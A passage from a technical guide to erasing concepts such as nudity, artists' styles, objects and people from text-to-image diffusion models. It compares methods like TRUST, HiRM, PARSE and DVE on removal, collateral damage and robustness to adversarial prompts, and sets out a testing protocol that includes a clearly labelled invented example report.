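A strict projection removes the shared part completely. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) describes CARE, which only reduces it. CARE collects vectors $b_1,\dots,b_M$ for concepts to keep and replaces the target direction $t$ with

$$d=\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m b_m b_m^{\top}+\gamma I\Bigr)^{-1}t$$

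In the two-dimensional example, with (1, 0) as the only retained vector, γ = 1 gives (0.3, 0.8), which halves the person component. At γ = 0.1 the direction is (0.55, 8), which is almost entirely bare skin once rescaled. By adjusting γ, a developer can trade protection against removal instead of choosing which features to protect absolutely.

### Training only the weights tied to the target

TRUST, the method of Mansi and colleagues, edits the cross-attention weights that currently contribute most to the target. It generates an image of the target, uses CLIP to score how well the image matches its prompt, and measures how sensitive this score is to each weight. It then updates only the weights whose sensitivity is at least two standard deviations above the average. TRUST repeats this selection after each update because the important weights change as the model adapts, whereas SalUn selects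 its weights once at the start.

One version of the loss penalizes the number of selected weights, and the other penalizes how sensitive the noise prediction is to those weights. Both also penalize worse predictions on 1,000 ordinary COCO images. The method assumes that the target concept depends on a small set of weights that other concepts don't need, at least after some adjustment.

For nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version that penalizes the number of weights gave these results:

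| Test | Unmodified model | TRUST |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.5% | 0.8% |
| P4D | 98.9% | 0.3% |
| UnlearnDiff | 79.7% | 1.2% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 96.8% | 6.2% |
| CLIP score, harmless captions | 31.3 | 30.95 |

FID changed by only 0.016. SalUn also stopped nearly all P4D attacks (1.3 percent succeeded), but its FID changed by 27.31. The CLIP-based choice of weights evidently contributes to the improvement along with repeated selection, because when Mansi and colleagues added repeated selection to SalUn, it still needed more than five times as many training steps.

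TRUST had the lowest attack rates in the comparison by Mansi and colleagues, and its FID barely changed. But FID on ordinary captions is a weak test of entanglement. In Wang and colleagues' test on objects, TRUST preserved only 76 percent of neighboring concepts.

### Changing the text encoder's first block

High-Level Representation Misdirection (HiRM) trains only the first block of the text encoder, where earlier work had located visual attributes (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026, *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*). Its loss compares the output of the last block with a chosen target, because complete meanings form only there.

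The destination can be a random vector or the vector of a broader concept, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". Nudity has no obvious broader concept, so its destination is the vector of a nude prompt minus the typical difference between prompts like "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment". The method assumes that a change in the first block can redirect the target's final meaning without disturbing other words, and it uses no list of concepts to preserve.

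The loss belongs at the end, as a simpler experiment shows. When Lee and colleagues pushed the first block's own output toward random vectors, nudity on the sexual I2P prompts fell from 24.8 to 0.8 percent, but the CLIP score for harmless captions dropped sharply, from 0.310 to 0.187.

The tests of styles and objects used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 60 painting styles and 20 kinds of object. Diff-QuickFix is an older method that solves directly for one matrix in the first block.

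| Method | Target style removed | Other styles kept | Target object removed | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 94.3% | 39.4% |
| Diff-QuickFix | 96.4% | 93.9% | 94.0% | 98.4% |
| HiRM, random destination | 95.5% | 89.3% | 93.2% | 98.2% |
| HiRM, broader concept | 96.2% | 92.7% | 96.2% | 97.8% |

HiRM has no clear advantage over Diff-QuickFix here, but it resisted attacks better when the removed concept was nudity. UnlearnDiff attacks succeeded 53.5 percent of the time against Diff-QuickFix and 19.0 percent against HiRM with the subtracted vector. For MMA-Diffusion attacks, the rates were 21.2 and 3.3 percent. HiRM also had a better CLIP score, 0.306 compared with 0.289 for Diff-QuickFix and 0.315 for the unmodified model.

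Lee and colleagues also combined an encoder from which HiRM had removed nudity with a denoising network from which another method, SPEED, had removed 50 celebrities. Recognition of the celebrities meant to stay fell from 88.5 to 79.3 percent. They describe this loss as marginal, but removing nudity made ordinary portraits of named people less accurate. This may be because HiRM redirects every token of a prompt equally, including tokens unrelated to the target, which they list as a limitation.

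Anyone who runs the model locally can easily replace an edited text encoder with the original CLIP encoder, which is public. ItD has the same weakness.

### Finding related words through guidance

Two words can have similar text vectors but different effects on an image, so *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) proposes PARSE, a method that compares words by their guidance directions. For each word in the text encoder's vocabulary, it computes the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt "a photo of [word]". It summarizes this difference at each layer of the U-Net and averages the result over seeds and steps.

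Words whose directions are closest to the target's become candidates for erasure. PARSE then uses CLIP to check stored images for each candidate, and keeps a word on the erase list only if its images consistently show the target. When the target is "apple", this check removes "fruit" from the erase list. All words not on the erase list form the retain list.

PARSE edits the value vectors in cross-attention. It takes the directions to be erased, removes any part that lies in the space of the retained words, as OrthoEraser does with its coupled features, and projects what remains out of the value vectors. It then attacks the edited model by searching for a text vector that brings the target back. If the part of this vector outside both the erased and retained spaces is large enough, PARSE removes that direction too. It repeats the search and removal for up to five rounds.

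The separability assumption is very strong. The retain list has about 40,000 words, while the text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 dimensions. If the protected space contained every retained word exactly, it would almost certainly fill the whole space and leave nothing to erase. In practice the method must protect a smaller set of main directions, and which concepts are safe depends on which directions are chosen.

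The table shows attack success for CCE, an attack that optimizes a text vector directly. AdaVD uses a similar projection without protecting retained words.

| Method | Nudity | Van Gogh | Garbage truck | FID after removing nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 84.9% | 65.5% | 97.1% | 14.23 |
| ESD | 86.1% | 27.2% | 93.8% | 14.95 |
| AdaVD | 86.3% | 74.8% | 95.5% | 15.51 |
| STEREO | 5.4% | 16.9% | 9.8% | 16.71 |
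| PARSE | 3.4% | 6.0% | 8.6% | 14.24 |

PARSE matches STEREO's robustness with almost no change in FID. The CCE attack resembles the search that PARSE uses during editing, which gives PARSE some advantage, but the prompt-based attacks also mostly failed. UnlearnDiff succeeded 5.4 percent of the time for nudity and never for the other two targets.

In the ablation, leaving out the repeated search raised the CCE attack's success rate for nudity from 3.4 to 24 percent. Leaving out the protection of retained words worsened FID from 14.24 to 15.20. Almost all the attack rates for the partial versions are whole numbers, unlike those in the main comparison, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

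Saha and colleagues show that the model can still draw a tow truck after they erase "garbage truck". They also report that their method preserves the retained words better than other methods do. Building the index of guidance directions takes about 4.9 hours on eight H100 processors, and each later edit takes about 11 minutes. The index consists of single vocabulary items, which they acknowledge is a weakness for concepts that depend on several words or on context.

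### Matching the method to the concept

**An artist's style** is the easiest case because it has a broad anchor, such as "painting", and the text usually names the artist. For a model on the developer's own servers, Diff-QuickFix and HiRM are good first choices because they need little compute, and ItD suits removing a long list of artists. For a model that others will download, PARSE or AGE is safer because both edit the denoising network. The evidence for all these methods comes from classifiers or CLIP scores, which may miss subtle changes in related styles.

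For removing an object, the best-supported choice is to use a close relative as the anchor while preserving the neighboring concepts that removal disturbs most, as AGE does. The anchor has to lie outside the category being removed. "Clumber spaniel" works for "English springer", but removing all dogs would require something like "wolf". If hostile prompts are a concern, PARSE has better evidence, although it comes from a single object. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on close neighbors, but did not include AGE or PARSE.

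CPE and ItD preserve other people best when the target is a person. CPE is better suited to a short list of people because each one needs its own modules. Using a generic anchor such as "person" avoids replacing the target with a likeness of someone else. The celebrity tests used names in fixed templates, so they didn't test whether a description, a misspelling or a famous role would make the model generate the person again.

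**Explicit content.** TRUST and PARSE report the best combination of low attack success and little change to harmless images. HiRM is a useful addition when the developer controls the text encoder, if portraits of people still pass a test afterward. The largest gap in the evidence is here, because the nudity experiments measure preservation mainly on everyday captions and not on closely related concepts such as swimwear, where overlap should do the most harm.

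Developers can't choose between closely matched methods from published numbers alone, because results for the same method differ between papers. Mansi and colleagues report that 21.1 percent of UnlearnDiff attacks on nudity succeed against AdvUnlearn, while Saha and colleagues report 5.4 percent. A developer should therefore test the two or three most suitable methods on the same model, with the same attacks and the same list of neighboring concepts.

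## Testing whether the concept has gone and what went with it

After removing a concept, a developer has to find out how often it still appears and what else the model can no longer generate. Edited models usually pass tests that use prompts naming the concept. Most failures appear with other prompts, starting noise or kinds of input.

### A protocol in seven parts

The tester runs every prompt on both the unmodified and the edited model, with the same starting noises, sampler and guidance scale. Without the unmodified model's images, the tester can't tell whether the edit made the donkeys worse or the model never drew them well. The tester should also keep the test prompts out of the edit's training data.

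| Test | Prompts or settings | Failure it reveals | What the images show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts | The concept's name and synonyms | The edit is too weak | The concept, whole or in fragments |
| Indirect prompts | Scenes that usually contain the concept but don't name it | Leakage | A jockey riding a horse |
| Variants and subtypes | Added colors, sizes and materials; narrower kinds | Removal tied to one wording | A red bird after the removal of "bird" |
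| Neighbor concepts | Lookalikes and words that often occur together | Collateral damage nearby | A deformed donkey, or another animal in its place |
| Unrelated controls | Other objects, alone and combined | General damage | Missing objects, mixed-up colors, blur |
| Many starting noises | The same prompts with 20 or more random starts | Removal that depends on chance | The concept in a few images out of many |
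| Hostile prompts | Inputs chosen to bring the concept back | Knowledge that a determined user can reach | The concept from text that seems unrelated or meaningless |

The cheapest tests come first, because a model that fails on direct prompts needs repair before anyone tests it further.

Testers can confirm that indirect prompts produce the target concept in the unmodified model with the check that *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) uses to choose training prompts. This check generates several images from each candidate prompt, using different seeds, and keeps the prompt only if a recognition model consistently finds the concept.

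The controls should include concepts that played no part in the edit, as *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) recommends. They should also include scenes with several objects, such as a red cup beside a blue book. *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026) found that aggressive erasure often makes models worse at such compositions, even when the prompt is unrelated to the target. *eval-unlearn* (2026) provides a common framework for reproducible comparisons, so developers needn't build all of this themselves.

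### Variants and subtypes

The benchmark in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* covers 79 everyday objects in 11 categories. Each object has 64 prompts, from the plain name to combinations such as "a small red wooden car". The benchmark's 5,056 prompts, with four images each, tested six removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A CLIP classifier gave these results:

| Method | Target and its variants still recognized | Other concepts recognized |
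|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% |

Even after removal with RECE or AdvUnlearn, a prompt for the target or one of its variants still produces it about a quarter of the time. The rate is lowest for prompts close to the concept's name and rises as the wording gets further from it. For example, all the methods removed "a bird", but the edited models still drew a red bird. Removing "a blue couch" removed too much, and every edited model then failed to draw a blue chair.

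Removing the name of a category from a model barely affects its ability to draw members of that category. After the removal of "vehicle", 92 to 95 percent of images generated from prompts for particular vehicles still showed a vehicle, compared with 96 percent for the unmodified model. In seven of the 11 categories, the rate stayed above 80 percent under every method. A developer who wants to remove all vehicles therefore has to list each type separately, such as cars, buses and bicycles. Removing the listed items one at a time worked better than removing them all at once. When the methods removed all 63 variants of "couch" together, the models still drew couches.

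The benchmark also revealed a side effect that object detectors miss. When a prompt asks for a wooden bench and a bird, a model edited to remove "bench" may draw a wooden bird. The unmodified model gave the kept object the wrong attribute in 35 percent of images, and the edited models did so in 52 to 61 percent. The word "wooden" still influences the image, and the bird is the only requested object left for it to describe. Testers therefore need to check the color and material of the remaining objects as well as their presence.

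### Lookalikes, pairs and damaged pictures

*Erasing More Than Intended* introduces EraseBench, a benchmark that groups neighboring concepts by how they relate to the target. The paper tested five methods on Stable Diffusion, using at least ten prompts per concept and ten images per prompt. One of the methods, Receler, trains small eraser modules against hostile prompts. The table shows averages over ten objects and their lookalikes, such as a cat and a tiger.

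| Method | Target recognized | Synonyms recognized | Similar objects recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% |

UCE preserves lookalikes best, but it also leaves most of the target reachable through synonyms such as "kitten".

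Damage also spreads between words that usually occur together, such as "sun" and "moon". The classifier recognized the related concepts in 89 percent of images before one word of such a pair was removed, 86 percent after removal with UCE, and 58 percent after removal with Receler. A list of neighbors should therefore include common word pairs, even if the things they name look different. In the subset group, removing "goldfish" tests whether the model can still draw a guppy or a koi. Recognition of related concepts in this group fell from 92 percent to 67 percent with MACE and 37 percent with Receler. Artists with similar styles were affected most, with recognition falling from 69 to 23 percent under Receler.

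Pictures of a neighboring concept can get worse even when the concept remains recognizable. EraseBench scores visible defects with a model trained on human feedback, and a higher score means fewer defects. Removing "cat" lowered this score from 87.7 to between 72.4 and 74.6 under the three methods tested, and UCE did no better than the others. The edited models produced animals with misaligned body parts, cropped or shrunken subjects, garbled lettering and soft detail. Eleven people compared pictures of non-target concepts from the original and UCE-edited models. They preferred the overall quality of the original model's pictures and found fewer distortions in them. The two models differed less in how well their pictures matched the labels.

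Adding neighbors to the list of concepts to preserve is only a partial remedy. When the EraseBench study removed "cat" and added lookalikes such as "tiger" to this list one at a time, the lookalikes improved but some defects remained. Adding unrelated concepts such as a house or a boat didn't prevent the defects. As the list of lookalikes grew, the removed concept gradually reappeared, so developers have to repeat the direct prompts whenever they extend the list.

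### Many starting noises

One image per prompt is too few for a removal test, as it is for a guidance sweep. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, ran 200 nudity prompts on edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, once with a fixed seed and then with 20 other starting noises. For prompts that passed the fixed-seed test, they also measured re-emergence, the share of the later images that showed nudity. The last column gives this share after their remedy.

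| Method | Failures, fixed seed | Failures, 20 noises | Re-emergence | Re-emergence with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | 41.0% | 35.9% | 31% | – |
| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% | – |
| EAP | 32.5% | 28.6% | 25% | 10% |
| MACE | 30.5% | 30.9% | 22% | – |
| Receler | 19.5% | 17.3% | 12% | 6% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% | 2% |
| ACE | 14.0% | 12.3% | 4% | 0.5% |

(EAP is the adversarial preservation method listed earlier as AP, and ACE constrains both the conditional and the unconditional prediction.)

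The fixed seed, with one image per prompt, gives nearly the same overall failure rate as 20 noises because the average already covers 200 prompts. But testers need many images per prompt before they can call any single prompt safe. A prompt with a 7 percent chance of failure per image has a 77 percent chance of producing at least one failure in 20 images.

Komaei Koma and colleagues trace the problem to training. Removal methods usually draw their starting noises at random, and once a removal is partly complete, few of those noises still lead to the concept. Most updates then correct images that were already safe. The remedy, adaptive noise sampling, generates an image from each of several candidate noises and has a classifier estimate the probability $A_i$ that the image contains the concept. It then multiplies the training loss for that noise by

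$$\frac{A_i}{\text{average of } A+\gamma}$$

where γ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose four candidates score 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0. The average is 0.4, so their weights are about 2.25, 1.5, 0.25 and 0, and training concentrates on the first two. In the experiments, the method scored 20 candidates at a time and trained on the four with the highest weights.

NudeNet guided the training, but Komaei Koma and colleagues judged the results with a different detector, so a model couldn't score well just by producing images that NudeNet misses. People also labeled 2,000 images per method, and their labels closely matched the detector's. Image quality, measured by FID, improved for ESD and Receler but worsened for ACE and EAP. In a test on objects, removal became slightly weaker for three of the four methods, while all four generated the remaining objects better. The remedy needs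 a training loop, so it can't improve UCE's one-step edit. Even with 20 noises, it can miss a rare one that brings the concept back.

### Hostile prompts and other inputs

The result of a hostile test depends on how long the attacker searches. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, attacked three versions of SD-Turbo, a fast model related to Stable Diffusion, each with sexual content removed by a different method. With 100 queries, no attack succeeded on any version. With 10,000 queries, the attack success rate reached 8 percent for ESD, 65 percent for UCE and 60 percent for TraSCE, a method that steers the sampling process. All three rates were still rising at that point, so an attack success rate means little unless the number of queries is reported with it.

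Their alternative is a statistical upper limit on leakage. The procedure samples many text vectors around the concept and uses one classifier to check whether each vector still expresses it. A second classifier checks the resulting images. The limit allows for both classifiers' errors and for the finite sample. The limits averaged 16.2 percent above ordinary attack success rates. The limit is formally defined for the average over a chosen distribution of text vectors, so a few vectors could still produce the concept every time, and a hostile user would look for those.

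Models accept inputs other than text prompts, so Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, also tested learned embeddings, which are text vectors fitted to example pictures, and inverted latents, which are starting noises computed backward from an existing picture. They removed the ten CIFAR-10 classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used an object detector to count how often each class returned.

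| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Hostile prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding learned on the edited model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Latent from the original model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Latent from the edited model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

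Receler's training against hostile prompts protected it from other hostile prompts but not from most of the other inputs. A developer should run these tests if users can upload pictures, add their own embeddings or download the weights.

The last row is weaker evidence than it appears that the concept remains in the model. If the same model computes the starting noise and then denoises it with the same empty prompt, the two processes nearly undo each other and reconstruct the user's picture. This could happen even if the model had no learned information about airplanes. The result still matters for an image-editing service, which may have to refuse such pictures.

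Weng and colleagues propose IRECE, a remedy applied during sampling. At one early step, it uses cross-attention to find the regions tied to the removed concept and replaces them with fresh noise. For latents from the edited model with an empty prompt, this lowered the rate to 35.1 percent for ESD, 54.4 percent for UCE and 42.2 percent for Receler.

### Lost knowledge or avoided output

A model may stop drawing a concept because it has lost the necessary information or because the prompt no longer leads to that information. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* calls these destruction-based removal and guidance-based avoidance. The difference matters most when the weights are published, since users can look for other ways to get at anything the model still contains.

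The study removed ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. Besides adversarial prompts and learned embeddings, it used two tests that don't search for a special input. In one, the original model performs the first ten of 50 denoising steps and the edited model completes the picture. In the other, the sampler adds extra noise after every step so the image can leave its usual denoising path, and the tester keeps the best match from several runs. Except in the last column, the percentages show how often a classifier recognized the removed concept.

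| Method | Name | Learned embedding | Hostile prompt | Completed picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
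| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

(The task vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent makes the model worse at predicting the concept.)

All seven methods seem to work when the prompt uses the concept's name. UCE and ESD-x fail every other test, which is the pattern expected from avoidance. Gradient ascent comes closest to destroying the knowledge but does the most damage elsewhere. RECE and STEREO are harder to classify, because RECE resists hostile prompts but not learned embeddings, while STEREO resists both but often completes a picture that the original model began. No single test can replace the others, since in some cases extra noise brought back a church after both hostile prompts and learned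 embeddings had failed.

What a model draws in place of the concept is another clue. As the edit grew stronger, models edited with gradient ascent or the task vector method tended to settle on one substitute, while those edited with ESD produced varied pictures, closer to those from an empty prompt. This clue is unreliable because avoidance can also lead to a consistent substitute.

Recovering a concept is evidence that the model still knows it only if the test didn't supply the knowledge. An embedding fitted to pictures of a church carries some information about churches, and a picture after ten denoising steps already has much of its layout. A useful control is to run the same test with an object the model has never learned, such as a newly designed toy. If the model draws the toy just as well, recovering the church is little evidence that the model still knows churches. If every test fails,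 the model may have lost the knowledge, or the search may have been too weak to find it.

### Weak measurements

Automatic judges can disagree about which method is best. In EraseBench, the CLIP classifier recognized lookalikes more often under UCE than under AdvUnlearn. A visual question-answering system found the requested objects slightly more often under AdvUnlearn (83.1 against 80.3 percent), though it covered fewer concepts. Automatic judges can also score the wrong part of an image. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* tested edited models by having them fill in a hidden part of a picture. A classifier recognized the concept in 62 to 69 percent of the results under every method, but it was given the whole picture, including the part of the object that the tester had left visible.

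Most of these tests also use a single guidance scale. M-ErasureBench used only w = 7.5, so its rates may not apply to a product that lets users raise the scale. Testing the edited model at several guidance scales would show whether they do.

An average can hide a neighbor that the edit has destroyed. If nine neighbors keep 95 percent of their accuracy and donkeys keep 5 percent, the average is still 86 percent. Each neighbor therefore needs its own row in the results, as the thirteen-method comparison showed for broader groups.

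A model can also look robust because its pictures are broken, which was Zhang and colleagues' objection to ANT. In Komaei Koma and colleagues' test, SalUn had only 1 percent re-emergence, far less than most other methods, but it also had the worst FID and the worst match between prompts and pictures. Testers can account for this by counting a removal as successful only if the target is absent and the rest of the requested scene remains.

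### An example report

All the numbers in this example are made up. A developer has removed "horse", including ponies, mares and foals, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The tester uses 20 starting noises per prompt and a guidance scale of w = 7.5 unless the table gives another value. Two people check every image in which the detector finds a horse, along with 500 in which it doesn't. Among the 500, they find two horses that the detector missed.

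| Test (invented data) | Images per model | Unmodified model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, direct prompts | 400 | 97% | 1% |
| Horse, indirect prompts | 600 | 62% | 14% |
| Horse, indirect prompts, w = 15 | 600 | 66% | 23% |
| Horse, added colors and sizes | 800 | 95% | 9% |
| Horse, prompts for ponies, mares and foals | 600 | 93% | 22% |
| Donkey recognized | 200 | 88% | 54% |
| Zebra recognized | 200 | 94% | 86% |
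| Deer recognized | 200 | 91% | 88% |
| Unrelated objects, one per picture | 400 | 90% | 89% |
| Unrelated objects, two per picture | 400 | 61% | 52% |

Three of the 20 direct prompts produced the four horses, so a test with one noise sample per prompt would probably have found none. With indirect prompts at w = 7.5, 71 percent of the edited model's images show the requested scene without a horse. Another 15 percent have neither a horse nor a recognizable scene, and the tester doesn't count these as successes.

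In a separate test, an automated search gets 1,000 tries at each of 50 hostile prompts. It produces a horse at least once for all 50 prompts on the unmodified model and for 19 on the edited one. The report gives the limit of 1,000 tries per prompt next to the result.

The edit isn't ready for a product that must not show horses. Too many ponies and foals still appear, and a higher guidance scale makes leakage worse. The three neighbors average 76 percent, but the edit harmed the model's ability to generate donkeys much more than that average suggests. The developer should add the subtypes to the list of concepts to remove and "donkey" to the list to preserve, then rerun the whole protocol with new prompts and noises. That run must include the direct prompts, because protecting donkeys may bring some horses back.

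## Applying the methods to flow-matching and few-step models

Most of the evidence so far comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has a U-Net, separate cross-attention layers and ordinary guidance. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX differ in several of these parts. Methods that only compare two predictions work on them with small changes. Methods that edit cross-attention matrices or rely on an external guidance scale can't be applied directly to models that lack those parts.

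### A velocity in place of noise

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use flow matching. The trainer mixes an image $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line, and the network learns the velocity, which is the direction from the image to the noise:

$$z=(1-\sigma)\,x_0+\sigma\,\epsilon,\qquad v=\epsilon-x_0$$

The sampler starts at σ = 1, pure noise, and steps against the velocity. For the toy image (1, −1) and the noise (0.5, 1), the velocity is (−0.5, 2). At σ = 0.6 the mixture is (0.7, 0.2), and subtracting 0.6 times the velocity gives back (1, −1).

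For a given noisy image z, the velocity $v$ equals (ε − z)/(1 − σ). The difference between two velocity predictions therefore has the same direction as the difference between the corresponding noise predictions, but is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − σ). Guidance, negative guidance and the ESD loss keep their formulas, with $v$ in place of ε. Thresholds and weights tuned on noise predictions need new values.

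### Text and image in one sequence

In a U-Net, every cross-attention layer receives the same text vectors. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX instead use joint attention, which puts the text and image tokens in one sequence and lets them attend to each other. The text vectors therefore change from layer to layer and depend partly on the image.

UCE requires knowing in advance which text vector enters each attention matrix, which isn't possible after the first joint layer. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) apply UCE only to the projections that first bring the text into the transformer.

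FLUX reads the prompt with both CLIP and T5, a text encoder trained on language alone. This weakens methods that depend on the geometry of CLIP's vectors. *Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) ran SAFREE on FLUX.1-dev with the I2P prompts, and nudity detections fell only from 605 to 440. *GEM* (2026) left two other methods, Receler and STEREO, out of its comparison because the methods or their existing code did not work on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.

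### Guidance built into the weights

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large uses ordinary guidance, with two predictions per step. FLUX.1-dev was trained by guidance distillation to reproduce in one pass what a guided model produces in two, so the network receives the guidance scale as an input and the sampler computes no separate unconditional prediction. An operator can still run a second pass with an empty or negative prompt, but this takes more compute.

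Few-step distillation is a separate procedure that trains a student model to do in one to four steps what its teacher does in dozens. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and FLUX.1-schnell learned from guided teachers and run without external guidance, so guidance is built into them at a fixed, undisclosed strength that users can't lower. They also have no unconditional branch for SafeCFG and StayFair to change.

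| Procedure | SD3.5 Large | FLUX.1-dev | SD3.5 Turbo, FLUX.1-schnell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering the guidance scale | Yes | Yes, through the input | No |
| Negative prompting | Yes | Yes, with an extra pass | Damages the picture |
| UCE | Only where text enters | Only where text enters | Only where text enters |
| ESD | Yes | Yes | Yes, but weaker |

### EraseAnything

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *EraseAnything*, present the first erasure method designed for these models. It trains a LoRA adapter and alternates between erasing and preserving. The erasing stage minimizes

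$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}}+\sum A_c$$

The first term is the ESD loss, computed on velocities. The second sums the attention from other tokens to the target's word, so training makes the model ignore that word. According to *FlowErase-RL* (2026), the preserving stage continues ordinary flow-matching training on other concepts and adds a contrastive term that compares the target's attention features with those of other words.

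Published comparisons disagree on whether EraseAnything removes nudity better than ESD. In Gao and colleagues' own figures for FLUX.1-dev, which Zhang and colleagues reprint, EraseAnything lowered nudity detections on I2P from 605 to 199, and ESD only to 506. Ziv and Sharif found that ESD did better on 1,000 prompts that were more explicit than I2P's. NudeNet flagged 25.6 percent of the unmodified model's images, 8.2 percent after EraseAnything and 5.7 percent after ESD.

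Differences in settings probably explain much of the conflict. Ziv and Sharif searched for good settings on the models they tested, and *GEM* notes that the choice of weights and settings for ESD is less established on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3. A poor result for an older method on a new model may therefore be due to poor tuning.

### Differential Vector Erasure

Differential Vector Erasure (DVE) changes the velocity during sampling and needs no training. At each step the model makes three predictions, for the user's prompt $c$, the unwanted concept $n$ and an anchor concept $a$. None of them is unconditional, which suits a model with built-in guidance. With $u=-v$ for the direction from noise to image, the method computes

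$$d=\frac{u(a)-u(n)}{\lVert u(a)-u(n)\rVert},\qquad s=u(c)\cdot d$$

The unit vector $d$ points from the unwanted concept toward the anchor, and a negative score $s$ means the image is moving the wrong way. If $s$ is below a threshold τ, the sampler uses

$$u^*=u(c)+\gamma\,(\tau-s)\,d$$

Otherwise it leaves the prediction alone.

Suppose $d$ is (1, 0), the user's direction is (−4, 3) and τ is −1. The score is −4. With γ = 1, the corrected direction is (−1, 3), which just meets the threshold. Concept Removal Guidance similarly makes the smallest sufficient change. With γ = 3, the value the method uses on FLUX, the corrected direction is (5, 3), well on the anchor's side. A harmless prompt with a score of −0.5 stays unchanged because its score is above the threshold.

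The table shows results for nudity on FLUX.1-dev, with "dressed" as the anchor. The I2P and FID values for the first three rows come from Gao and colleagues.

| Method | I2P detections | Ring-A-Bell attacks | P4D attacks | MMA-Diffusion attacks | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 605 | 94.7–97.9% | 72.8% | 30.8% | 21.32 |
| ESD | 506 | 56.8–64.2% | 47.7% | 15.4% | 23.08 |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 58.9–67.4% | 40.4% | 11.2% | 21.75 |
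| DVE | 146 | 5.3–15.8% | 17.2% | 7.1% | 21.70 |

DVE has the lowest attack success rates, but the attacks use fixed sets of prompts that nobody optimized against DVE, so an attacker who targets it directly could do better. The MMA-Diffusion prompts also succeed far less often on FLUX.1-dev, even unmodified, than they did on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Selective correction greatly helps protect harmless pictures. When Zhang and colleagues added the difference at every step regardless of the score, only 22 detections remained, but FID rose to 41.54. The settings also worked on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where they reduced detections from 277 to 77.

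For objects, they erased 12 ImageNet classes one at a time, using a broader category as the anchor where possible, such as "ball" for "golf ball". A classifier still recognized the erased object in 3.3 percent of images, compared with 26.3 percent for ESD and 28.8 percent for EraseAnything. It recognized the other objects in 86.3 percent, close to the unmodified model's 88.3 percent. When they erased three objects at once, recognition of the other objects fell to 71.7 percent. The classes are mostly easy to tell apart, like a goose and a gas pump, so the test is weak evidence about how the method affects neighbor concepts. Damage to neighbors is a concern on FLUX, where ESD destroyed most of them in Wang and colleagues' test.

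Negative prompting nearly matched DVE on I2P, with 163 detections, but failed on objects, which the classifier still recognized in 82.9 percent of images. The I2P prompts rarely name nudity, whereas the object prompts name the object. The common shortcut of replacing the empty prompt with the negative one fails when the main prompt names the unwanted content. If both prompts are "goose", the two predictions are equal, so the rule returns the prediction for a goose. The full rule with three predictions avoids this if its negative weight λ is at least *w*.

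DVE raises the time per image from 5.45 to 16.37 seconds. Correcting only the first eight of 28 steps takes 8.56 seconds and leaves 212 detections. Zhang and colleagues report no results on few-step models.

### Value Sign Flip

Few-step models need a different kind of negative prompt. In *VSF*, Guo and Du (2025) forced ordinary guidance on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, with four steps and "lake" as the negative prompt. The lake stayed and the trees became oversaturated. Ban and colleagues found that in older models, a negative prompt cancels content that has already begun to form, and a few-step sampler leaves little time for that.

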